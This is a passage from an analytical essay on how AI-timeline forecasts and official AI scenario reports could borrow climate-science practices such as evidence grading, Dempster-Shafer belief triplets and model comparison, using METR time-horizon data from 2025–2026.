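C = (C₁C₂ + C₁I₂ + I₁C₂) / (1 − K)

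with the same formula for N, and I = I₁I₂ / (1 − K).

Lohn applies both rules to two invented experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The answer depends mostly on how the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80%.

| Reading of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| All evidence against | Dempster | 4% | 4% |
| All evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
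| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 8% | 59% |

Combining two experts' estimates of 15% and 20% can therefore give a belief of 32% or 4%. An analyst who has only those probabilities can't know which is right without asking the experts how much of the remainder is evidence against the outcome and how much is ignorance.

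### A timeline question as a triplet

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the triplet might work for the question of whether AI will meet LEAP's definition of AGI by the end of 2030.

A forecaster might count the fast growth in METR's time horizons as support for the milestone. Support against it would include Naam's finding that horizons are far shorter on companies' own research tasks, and the definition's requirement that AI master every mainly non-physical occupation. Ignorance would cover the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment and the question of whether gains in coding will carry over to other jobs. If the forecaster settles on [0.2, 0.3, 0.5] for support for, support against and ignorance, belief is 20%, plausibility is 0.2 + 0.5 = 70%, and the probability by Lohn's formula is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 40%.

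Now suppose Anthropic publishes the evidence, and it supports both sides in the same proportion as before. The triplet might become [0.36, 0.54, 0.10].

| | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 20% | 70% | 40% |
| After publication | 36% | 46% | 40% |

The probability hasn't changed, but most of the ignorance has gone, so there is much less reason to delay a decision in the hope of better evidence. A reader who follows only the probability would think nothing had been learned.

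A full timeline needs a triplet for every date. Plotted over time, belief and plausibility form two rising curves with a gap between them, much like the edges of the probability box for sea-level rise.

### Objections to the rule

Dempster's rule assumes that its sources are independent, which AI forecasters are not. Suppose a colleague of the forecaster above reads the same reports and reaches the same [0.2, 0.3, 0.5]. Dempster's rule combines the two into about [0.27, 0.44, 0.28], so ignorance falls from 50% to 28% even though neither person has learned anything. With five identical forecasters, it falls to 7%. Lohn recognises the problem and suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence. With equal weights, this takes the geometric mean of each number in the triplets and rescales the results to add up to 1, which leaves identical triplets unchanged. However,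 the analyst has to choose weights again, a difficulty the triplets were supposed to ease.

Normalising can also give absurd answers when sources conflict strongly. Lohn acknowledges this and cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, who made the objection famous with an example about two doctors. In an equivalent example for timelines, one expert puts 99% on AGI before 2030 and 1% on the 2030s, while another puts 1% on the 2030s and 99% on 2040 or later. Both give some probability only to the 2030s, and the product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 99.99% as conflict and rescales the remainder to 100%, making AGI certain to arrive in a decade that both experts thought very unlikely. Yager's rule assigns the 99.99% to ignorance instead, which avoids the false certainty but loses the experts' one point of agreement, that AGI is unlikely to arrive in the 2030s.

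Belief and plausibility are also not always safe limits for a probability. Under one reading, the two experts who gave 15% and 20% have a combined belief and plausibility of 4%, which is lower than either expert's estimate. A planner would be wrong to treat 4% as the highest reasonable probability. Planners would most want reliable limits when the evidence conflicts, but Lohn warns against interpreting belief and plausibility as limits in that case.

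Triplets are also hard to check against events. Forecasters have years of practice with probabilities and can see from results like Todd's where they went wrong. An expert who always answered [0, 0, 1], meaning complete ignorance, could never be wrong, but the answer would be useless. Lohn accepts that triplets may be less accurate than probabilities and defends them mainly as a clearer way to think and communicate about risk.

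None of these objections applies to the simplest part of the proposal. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The probability can still be scored later, and nobody needs a rule for combining the other two answers.

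## Official AI reports that give scenarios without probabilities

In 2026, ministers could look for answers to Lohn's questions about the evidence in four official documents on the future of AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly wealthy member countries, published a paper in February, the same month as the second International AI Safety Report. The UK's Government Office for Science published its report in June, and a new United Nations panel published one in July. None of the documents' summaries gives a probability for fast or slow progress.

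### The OECD's four trajectories

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four scenarios.

- **Progress Stalls:** The best AI systems of 2030 are much like those of 2025.
- **Progress Slows:** AI does well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days, and people review its important decisions.
- **Progress Continues:** AI does many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with only general direction from people.
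- **Progress Accelerates:** AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work.

The team reviewed published research, interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics, and revised the scenarios after comments from a larger OECD expert group. It used only information available up to October 2025. For each scenario, it scored AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. The scores don't change under Progress Stalls, while under Progress Accelerates seven abilities reach 5 and the two physical abilities reach 4.

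The paper lists reasons for and against each scenario. One reason to predict a stall is that larger models may already be bringing smaller gains than developers expected, but researchers have kept finding better algorithms for years and will probably find more. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of the four scenarios.

To make the scenarios concrete, they also extended METR's time horizons to mid-2030. For software tasks, they started with GPT-5's 50%-success horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. Three of the scenarios then follow curves that slow down, stay steady or speed up, as the invented models do.

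| Scenario | Rule | Software horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Every doubling takes 7 months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time | More than a month |

The scenario's 24 days appear to be 24-hour days. The team counts a month as 43,830 minutes, which is every hour of a calendar month and equals more than four months of full-time work. On that count, 24 days is 576 hours, or about 14 working weeks. A minister would probably read "24 days" as about a month at the office and underestimate the work in the scenario by a factor of three.

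Progress Accelerates uses the same 10% as *AI 2027*, and Hobbs and colleagues call the figure "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 with 30% and in 2034 with 3%. Even steady doubling would reach the same point by 2037. The choice of curve matters much less where progress is slow. The time a car can drive itself without human help has doubled only every 20 months, so the three scenarios with growth give 10 hours, one day and one day.

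### Three more reports for governments

More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, helped to produce the International AI Safety Report. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) draw on the OECD's scenarios and write that progress by 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically. A shortage of data or energy might cause a slowdown, and AI that speeds up AI research might cause an acceleration. They add that current trends are "consistent with continued improvement", but this doesn't rank the three scenarios by likelihood.

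They are more specific about risks. They write that criminals' use of AI for scams and fraud is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. This grades the evidence in ordinary words, so a minister can see what is missing. Their summary of progress to 2030 gives no similar grade for any of the three paths.

The Government Office for Science built its scenarios from important uncertainties that nobody can yet resolve. For its first set, in 2023, it used five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. It removed those that didn't make sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update uses the same method with six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation.

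Progress slows in two of the five new scenarios, continues in two and speeds up in one. In both slow scenarios, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks, but in one of them, Open Frontier, many more people and firms use AI, and it causes much more disruption.

The office says the likelihood of each scenario is outside its scope. Yet its first key finding is that AI capabilities "will continue to increase", so even its slowest scenarios don't include a complete stall. The OECD paper from four months earlier had presented a stall as plausible.

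The United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 scientists, in 2025 to record where researchers agree and disagree. The panel's preliminary report (2026) cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI can do has been doubling every four to seven months. The panel expects that if this continues, AI agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks.

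Doubling times of four and seven months produce very different forecasts. Starting from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026, doubling every seven months gives about 2,100 hours by mid-2030, or a year of one person's work, while doubling every four months gives about 98,000 hours, or 49 years of work.

The panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. An IPCC agreement grade applies to a single finding, but this description covers the whole report, so it can't show how far the members agreed about the pace of progress. The panel's first full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

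| Source | What a minister learns about progress | What a minister learns about the support |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | Four paths to 2030, from a stall to human level or beyond | All plausible, with reasons for and against each |
| Bengio and colleagues | Slower, steady and much faster progress are all possible | All plausible, and current trends fit further improvement |
| Government Office for Science | Five stories at three speeds | No likelihoods, but capabilities will keep increasing |
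| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Task lengths double every four to seven months | Broad consensus on the report as a whole |

The similarity of these documents is weak evidence that they are right. Seven of the nine experts the OECD team interviewed also chaired or advised the International AI Safety Report, and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, co-chairs the UN panel.

### The case for leaving probabilities out

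The simplest reason these reports omit probabilities is that nobody has a sound basis for them. The experts the OECD interviewed disagreed widely, had low confidence in their own predictions and warned that developments no one had thought of could occur. The record of AI forecasting supports their caution, since even the forecasts LEAP's experts made in spring 2026 were out of date within months. IPCC authors with evidence this weak would also have to withhold a full probability distribution.

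The Government Office for Science goes further and argues that when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, uncertainty is different from risk, and more data and calculation won't resolve it. People with a forecast tend to plan for the future they expect. Scenarios are meant to make them consider other futures, but a minister who sees "10%" next to the most alarming scenario may skip it.

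Giving these scenarios probabilities also poses a logical problem, because probabilities add up to 100% only if the outcomes don't overlap and together cover every case. The British scenarios overlap, since the real future could mix several of them or move from one to another, and the OECD's list isn't complete. Detailed scenarios are also improbable, because each added detail can turn out wrong. If all 32 of the original British combinations had been equally probable, the five selected would have had a combined probability of only 16%. Printing 3% next to each would then have been accurate, but it wouldn't have helped readers decide whether to prepare for fast progress.

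Finally, governments can often act without probabilities. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, point out that ordinary risk assessment requires estimating how likely and how severe a harm would be. For AI there is little history to learn from, the models change quickly, and tests don't always predict how a model behaves after release. A government may know that AI can help with cyberattacks without knowing how many more attacks to expect. It can still fix weak systems, limit how far damage spreads and keep the ability to change course.

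The logical argument holds for detailed stories but not for the broad speeds of progress behind them. "Slowed", "continued" and "taken off" need not overlap if their boundaries are defined. The lack of a sound basis for numbers is a good reason to withhold a precise figure, but not to leave out how much evidence supports each possibility.

### What an unranked list hides

"Plausible" has no agreed threshold. It could mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance, and readers will supply their own number. The easiest assumption is that all the scenarios in a report are equally likely, which gives the OECD's Progress Accelerates 25% and the British take-off scenario 20%. These figures come only from how the authors divided the future into scenarios. If the British experts had added a sixth scenario that also involved a take-off, the implied probability of take-off would have risen from 20% to 33% without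 any new evidence.

Hobbs and colleagues had some evidence for ranking the scenarios. When they asked experts what AI would be able to do in 2030, the answers matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues. Only some of the experts thought a stall was plausible, and only some thought Progress Accelerates was. The paper reports this in its last section before the conclusions, but the executive summary mentions only that the experts agreed nobody could discount any scenario.

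The paper's reasons against a stall also come close to grading its likelihood. The authors expect better algorithms, and they think larger models and more training in reasoning will probably bring at least some improvement, even if the gains disappoint. If they are right on both points, a complete stall is unlikely. But a minister who reads only the summary sees the stall listed first, with no sign that it is less likely than the other scenarios.

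A report can tell readers which conclusion the evidence favours and admit in the same sentence that the conclusion could be wrong. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote that it was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

### Testing the scenarios against late 2026

Because the OECD team published its starting values and rules, readers can calculate what each scenario implies for today. In November 2026, thirteen months after the cut-off, the software horizon would be 4.6 hours under Progress Stalls, 7.4 under Progress Slows, 8.3 under Progress Continues and 8.8 under Progress Accelerates. By Faisal's account, the actual horizon was about one work week, or 40 hours, which is more than four times the horizon in the fastest scenario.

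Measurement problems can't explain a gap this large. Counting from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, raises the fastest scenario only to about 11 hours. Dividing 40 hours by 2.3, ErnestScribbler's allowance for errors in the human times, still leaves 17 hours. The flat stretch in Nguyen and Fithian's curve ends at 30 minutes, well below the starting value.

The error was in the initial doubling time, which all four scenarios set at seven months. They differ only in what happens to it later. After 13 months, the three scenarios with growth are less than an hour and a half apart, so the shape of the curve has hardly mattered yet. Steady doubling every 3.6 months, the pace that Faisal reports, would have given 28 hours. The scenarios cover a wide range of structural uncertainty but leave out the parameter uncertainty that mattered first.

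The OECD team's **Progress Stalls** scenario, as written, is no longer possible unless AI gets worse. In February 2026, when the paper came out, the lower bound of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, which was already above the scenario's ceiling. Progress could still stall at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI might advance quickly until 2027 and then level off, and they list a collapse in investment as one possible cause. In December 2026 the OECD warned that a crash in AI shares could slow the world economy in 2027 and 2028, according to Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’* (2026). A crash would also leave AI companies with less money for data centres.

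AI is close to the software figure that the Progress Slows scenario gives for mid-2030, and at the recent pace would pass it within about two months. In the scenario, AI also reaches a researcher's level in mathematics by 2030, and Todd counted hundreds of important open problems that AI had already solved by October 2026. The scenario could still be right about robots and social skills.

The Progress Continues scenario gives a time horizon of 576 hours in mid-2030. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours, AI would reach 576 hours in early 2028 at the recent pace, or in early 2029 if the doubling time returned to seven months.

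The **Progress Accelerates** scenario has gained support. The paper argued against it partly by citing a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 20%. METR has since found a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which is more direct evidence about AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this speed-up rules out the strongest version of the view that a shortage of computing power would hold research back. The shortage could still start to slow research later, and Davidson thinks that version was always more believable.

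Work that needs judgement is the main reason for doubt. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Naam adds that between June and October the time horizon on OpenAI's research tasks grew much more slowly than METR's trend would suggest.

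The evidence of late 2026 therefore favours very fast progress on tasks with a checkable answer, but doesn't settle how fast progress is on other tasks. None of the four main scenarios describes that combination, because they assume that AI's different abilities keep improving at their current relative rates. The closest is a variant called "AI as a Narrow Tool", in which AI gets better at coding and mathematics but can't apply those skills elsewhere. Hobbs and colleagues list it under Progress Stalls, where readers are unlikely to look for an AI that can do a week of programming.

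The paper's experts had predicted this. They expected rapid gains in mathematics, programming and structured reasoning, and slower gains on open-ended tasks that are hard to check. The paper reports this in an annex, though a minister would have found it more useful than the list of four speeds. On overall speed, the same experts leaned towards the two middle scenarios, which both proved too slow in the first year. The writers were right to distrust that ranking, but they could have published it with low confidence and given higher confidence to the forecast about different kinds of task.

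The British scenarios are much harder to test. They describe how AI compares with people across cognitive tasks in 2030, and nothing that happened in 2026 rules any of them out. The Government Office for Science chose broad outcomes so that new AI models wouldn't make its scenarios obsolete, but this also means ministers will learn little from new evidence about which scenario they are in.

### How emissions scenarios differ

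The IPCC doesn't assign probabilities to its emissions scenarios either, and few people fault it for this. The scenarios describe how much greenhouse gas people might emit, which depends largely on what governments do after reading the report. The IPCC does give results with stated likelihoods for each scenario, such as likely ranges for sea-level rise under low and very high emissions.

Leaving out probabilities causes problems even when the scenarios depend on people's choices. Current policies lead to emissions between those two pathways, so someone who treats the very high one as equally likely will prepare for the wrong thing.

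The AI scenarios mix choices with facts about the technology. In the OECD paper, progress might stall because current methods reach their limits, investors withdraw, the public is wary or governments step in. A minister can influence whether governments step in, but not whether larger models keep improving. The climate equivalent would be a report that listed climate sensitivities of 2°C, 3°C and 5°C as three plausible scenarios without ranking them by likelihood. It would leave out what Sherwood's team learned about how hard it is to reconcile the extremes with the evidence.

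The British scenarios leave out UK policy choices, but they still combine other governments' choices about cooperation and companies' choices about adopting AI with assumptions about the technology's limits.

Choices and facts are harder to separate for AI than for the climate. AI improves partly because companies spend more, and they spend more when it improves, whereas the physics of ice doesn't depend on what investors believe. To separate the two for AI, an analyst would first have to assume a level of spending. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that developers could keep quadrupling the computing power used for training every year until about 2030, when electricity may become the limit. Whether they do so is a choice for companies, investors and governments, and a report could leave it without a probability. The report could still grade the evidence on how much AI would improve if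 they did, because that is a question about the technology.

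## Which climate practices carry over to AI timelines

Grading the evidence on AI progress would be harder than grading the evidence on climate sensitivity. Climate scientists share a physical theory, and many groups build models, which they can test against records going back to the nineteenth century. They estimate the same quantity from one report to the next, work mostly with public data, and have years to debate the evidence. AI forecasters have much less of all this, but several of the IPCC's practices don't depend on these advantages.

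### Theory and independent groups

Every climate model has to obey the same energy budget. Marvel and Webb dispute how the 2020 assessment combined its evidence, but both sides accept the same equation and disagree about which terms to add to it. Scientists could reject a model that broke the budget, however well it matched past temperatures.

Nobody can reject an AI timeline model for breaking an established law. METR's trend is an observed regularity, and researchers have no accepted theory of how long it should last. With no law to cite, titotal argued that a curve reaching infinity on a fixed date was implausible. Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that the field is in what the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers don't yet agree on what counts as evidence. If so, more data may not settle which shape of curve is right.

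AI forecasting also has few models, and most come from one person or a small team. According to Sarma and colleagues, nobody has systematically replicated Cotra's biological anchors or Tom Davidson's model of how AI speeds up AI research, though both have been influential.

Some of the same people are also involved in several of these sources. Nikola Jurkovic, who helped make the forecast behind *AI 2027*, is one of the eleven contributors to the November capability update by Kinniment and colleagues. Cotra now works at METR, whose measurements the AI Futures Project uses. Sarma and colleagues thank both Cotra and Kokotajlo for comments on their review. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but an assessor who counted these people as independent would rate agreement too high.

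Criticism of model structure has also been rare. A modeller with experience in health economics argued this in an essay for a competition on AI risk, after searching the online forums where much of the work appears. The modeller found many ways to estimate parameters but only one published structure, which multiplies the probabilities of six steps to get the risk of catastrophe.

That structure leaves out timing. The modeller added it, so that researchers might make AI safe before a catastrophe happened, and kept the same survey answers as inputs. The estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Some of the lost probability shifted to other disasters, such as nuclear war, and the modeller doesn't claim that the new structure is better in every respect. Still, almost a third of the estimated risk depended on an assumption that few people had questioned. The essay is a few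 years old, and titotal's critique shows that people do now criticise model structure, though mostly when a volunteer decides to.

### What a match with past data proves

Even in climate science, a good match with past data is weaker evidence for a model than it seems. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) concludes that climate models that use AI to learn from past observations can match their training record without being physically consistent. The models are trained on data from 1979 to 2014 and tested on data from 2015 to 2024. They receive observed sea temperatures but no information about carbon dioxide, so they can reproduce recent warming without representing its cause.

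A curve fitted to METR's time horizons has the same weakness, and its record starts only in 2019. There is almost nothing to test for longer forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' dates looked no different from non-experts' dates or from older predictions that had already failed. Forecasters can score themselves on short-range questions, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did for *AI 2027*, but skill at predicting next year's test scores may not extend to predicting AGI.

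### Moving targets

Charney's panel in 1979 and the IPCC in 2021 estimated essentially the same quantity. The AI Futures Project has changed its main milestone twice in 19 months, from the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder and then to the Superhuman AI Researcher. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI or something close to it. Mowshowitz lists six events that people may mean when they talk about timelines. The earliest is the development of a system with some particular ability, and the last is the death of every human.

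Sarma and colleagues write that leading AI tests often stop being useful within two years of release because the best systems all score near the maximum. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

A forecast may also change what it predicts. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, began as an observation by Gordon Moore. The chip industry then built its shared plans around it, and Moore came to describe it as "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues think optimistic AI forecasts could similarly speed up development by attracting money and talent, while pessimistic ones could slow it by reducing investment.

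In their November article, Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and called for a pause, or at least a substantial slowdown. They sensibly assumed no deliberate slowdown when making the forecast, but if companies took their advice, the milestone would probably come later, and nobody would find out whether the forecast had been right. Estimates of climate sensitivity don't have this problem, because the physics doesn't depend on what anyone publishes.

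### Private evidence and short-lived results

Anthropic stated in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

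METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Climate researchers seldom face such restrictions. Lehner's team could compare 49 models built by others because the modelling centres share their results.

AI forecasts also go out of date much faster than climate assessments. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to help less with research before that point. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their dates had hardly changed and that better modelling and evidence made them "somewhat more confident". Twelve weeks later, METR's report led them to replace the forecast. By contrast, Sherwood's wider range for climate sensitivity still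 contains the revised estimates published six years later.

### Sorting the practices

This table sorts the IPCC's practices, and some from climate research more broadly, by what they require.

| Practice | What it requires | Use for AI timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Grades for evidence and agreement | Published work to compare | Now |
| Traceable accounts | Authors who write down their reasons | Now, with gaps marked where evidence is secret |
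| Separate results for each model structure | At least two structures | Now |
| Individual views recorded before discussion | A few willing forecasters | Now |
| Comparison of models on common inputs | Several teams, one milestone and held-back data | After new work |
| Separate measures of parameter and structural spread | Many runs of each model | After new work |
| Weighting models by their match with the past | A long record that bears on the future | Possibly never |
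| A likelihood for a distant date | High confidence in the whole distribution | Possibly never |
| Assessments that take several years | Evidence that changes slowly | No |

AI forecasters can already use the climate practices that concern how people report what they know, even with a weak theory or a short record. The easiest is for each forecaster to write down a date and reasons before seeing anyone else's. If Lifland had written down an earlier estimate, for example, readers could have seen how much the simple uplift model influenced his other parameters in August. AI forecasters could also publish these first estimates, since groups of three or four people have little to lose by doing so.

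Sarma and colleagues have come closest to grading AI findings. They rate the robustness of six signals as high, medium or low.

| Signal | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High |
| Capital investment | High |
| The shift of forecasts towards earlier dates | High |
| Continued gains from larger models | Medium |
| Specific dates | Low |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low |

A single grade doesn't work well for AI timelines. The grade discussed here covers how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. The shift towards earlier dates is graded "high", with a warning that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. With the IPCC's two grades, an assessor could give the shift high agreement and medium evidence, which would show readers that the evidence is the weaker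 part.

A more modest proposal is to borrow only the likelihood words. *AIS terminology proposal* (Egg Syntax, 2024) suggests that AI safety researchers use the IPCC's terms whenever they describe a probability in words, especially in public. Egg Syntax also raises the main objection, that the scale has no words for extreme risks, such as a chance of 99.99%, but authors should give numbers for those anyway.

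Borrowing the IPCC's likelihood terms would clear up some confusion. When Lifland and colleagues write that a Superhuman AI Researcher will "likely" arrive in 2027, they could mean 55% or 80%, whereas an IPCC author would mean at least 66%. Their 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 almost exactly matches the IPCC's range for "about as likely as not". But readers would learn nothing from that phrase about the support for the estimate, and many would take it to mean that nobody knows, a use the IPCC forbids. Borrowing the terms without the IPCC's confidence grades would make AI forecasts easier to read but would not show how far to trust them.

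### A comparison project for timeline models

In 1989 climate scientists began comparing their atmosphere models by running them with the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) describes this as the first coordinated comparison of physics-based climate models, and applies the same design to models that use AI. Two researchers proposed AIMIP in late 2024 and its first evaluation appeared in May 2026, so a new comparison can produce results in about a year and a half.

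No such project seems to exist for AI timelines. Sarma and colleagues recommend several parts of one, including independent replication, rival models with different structures, a shared record of each model's assumptions, and "red teams" that look for the conditions under which a forecast would fail.

Organisers of a model comparison could give every team the same data up to a cut-off date, the same assumed future spending on computing and the same definition of the milestone. The teams might use the AI Futures Model, Davidson's model, an updated version of the biological anchors model, and GATE, a model from Epoch AI that also covers the wider economy, with a simple trend line as a baseline. Each team would run its model with and without AI contributing to AI research, then repeat the runs with many parameter values. The spread of results within each model would measure parameter uncertainty,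 and the differences between models given the same inputs would mostly measure structural uncertainty. Few climate centres have enough computing power for that many runs, but timeline models need little.

Published numbers are enough for a very small version. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 20 August 2025) gives the doubling time of METR's horizon as about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The longest horizon at that time was GPT-5's, at 137 minutes. The table uses only these numbers to forecast the horizon on 20 November 2026, 457 days later.

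| Doubling time at the start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 10 hours | 11 hours |
| 185 days | 13 hours | 15 hours |
| 135 days | 24 hours | 35 hours |

The table varies a parameter by row and the model structure by column. Under steady doubling, the choice of parameter value moves the forecast by 14 hours. The choice of structure moves it by 11 hours in the bottom row and by about one hour in the top row. The actual horizon was about 40 hours, so all six forecasts were too low and the fast, accelerating one was closest.

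That doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. Steady doubling every 111 days would also have given 40 hours, so this test can't distinguish progress that keeps accelerating from progress that sped up once. A proper comparison would use several cut-off dates and score each model on its whole probability curve. Even then, a model that did well might fail later, as the climate models trained on past observations might.

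### A specimen assessment

The example below applies the IPCC's 2010 rules to three findings, using public evidence up to early December 2026. No assessment team has produced or approved these grades, and a real team might choose different ones.

| Finding | Evidence | Agreement | What the assessor can state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of software ability | Medium | High | The time horizon is doubling in less than seven months (high confidence), probably every three to six (medium confidence) |
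| AI's speed-up of AI research | Limited | Medium | AI is speeding up research at Anthropic (medium confidence), by a factor of 1.2 to 2.6 (low confidence) |
| Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher | Limited | Low | Dates for each model structure, with no probability or confidence level |

METR measures the growth of software ability directly, and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of its earlier data hardly changed the doubling time. The evidence is only medium because one organisation supplies most of it and most of the human completion times for the longest tasks are estimates. The doubling time also depends on the starting point. Counting from GPT-5 gives about 3.6 months, but counting from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 gives a little over five.

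Forecasters largely agree on the pace. ryan_greenblatt had 135 days (about 4.5 months) for 2025, and in April Kokotajlo and colleagues used 4 and 4.5 months. But they all used METR's data, so their agreement doesn't make the data more reliable. The finding covers self-contained tasks with a clear test of success. Naam's figures for research tasks inside companies are much lower, and a claim about those tasks would need its own grades.

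Most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from one company. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, and that METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The estimate of total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under reasonable changes of method. The estimate for AI alone, a factor of 1.2 to 2.6, depends on METR's 80% guess, which the public can't check.

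Agreement is medium. Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's, but the two interpreted some of the same data differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR has seen more evidence than the public has and might justifiably grade it higher. The assessor should report the higher grade as METR's judgement and leave the public grade unchanged, because other researchers can't check what METR saw. The assessor can include this low-confidence finding under the IPCC's exception for matters of major concern, because the next finding depends on it.

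**Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher.** The dates in the top two rows come from Lifland and colleagues, and all three rows assume no deliberate slowdown.

| How progress continues | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Recent trends continue, with no extra acceleration from automated research | July 2027 to mid-2028 |
| AI does more of the research and progress keeps speeding up | February 2027 to late 2027 |
| Shortages of computing or data slow progress | Early 2028 to early 2033, or never |

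The bottom row is a rough calculation, since nobody appears to have published a date for this milestone under such limits. The top row implies a wait of 8 to 20 months from November 2026, with progress at about 1.9 times its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If shortages slowed progress to that earlier pace, the wait would be 15 to 38 months, ending between early 2028 and early 2030. At half the earlier pace, it would be 30 to 76 months, ending between mid-2029 and early 2033. If shortages stopped progress altogether, reaching the milestone would require a new method.

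Some evidence supports such limits. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the supply of high-quality human text between 2026 and 2032, and it's unclear whether AI-written text can fully replace it. They also describe a view that hardware, data or a lack of theoretical insight will keep holding research back. People who hold this view think a decade or more could pass between automated research and superintelligence, but that is a later stage, so their view doesn't help date this milestone. However, Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic, though the supporting analysis is secret.

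Agreement is low. Lifland and colleagues expect the milestone in 2027. Mowshowitz gives that less than an even chance but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that AI's success on tasks with a checkable answer extends to open-ended research. They had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, and the results would help decide between the rows.

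The 2010 rules don't allow a confidence level when evidence is limited and agreement is low, so the assessor can't pool the rows into a median. A weaker statement about the same milestone would qualify for a confidence level. For example, an assessor could say with high confidence that the public evidence doesn't rule out arrival in 2027.

All three sets of grades should expire. METR's next measurements could change the grades within weeks, so an assessor might withdraw them after three months unless someone has rechecked them.

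### Slow adoption is a separate question

None of the dates above depends on how fast people adopt AI. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of human and organisational change, more than the pace of technical progress, will limit how fast society changes.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They object both to people who ignore this delay and to people who treat it as the end of the discussion. They would ask which parts of the process could safely go faster, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations.

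The historical evidence on adoption is mixed. Sarma and colleagues note that electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory, so ChatGPT's user growth is weak evidence of how soon AI will change the economy.

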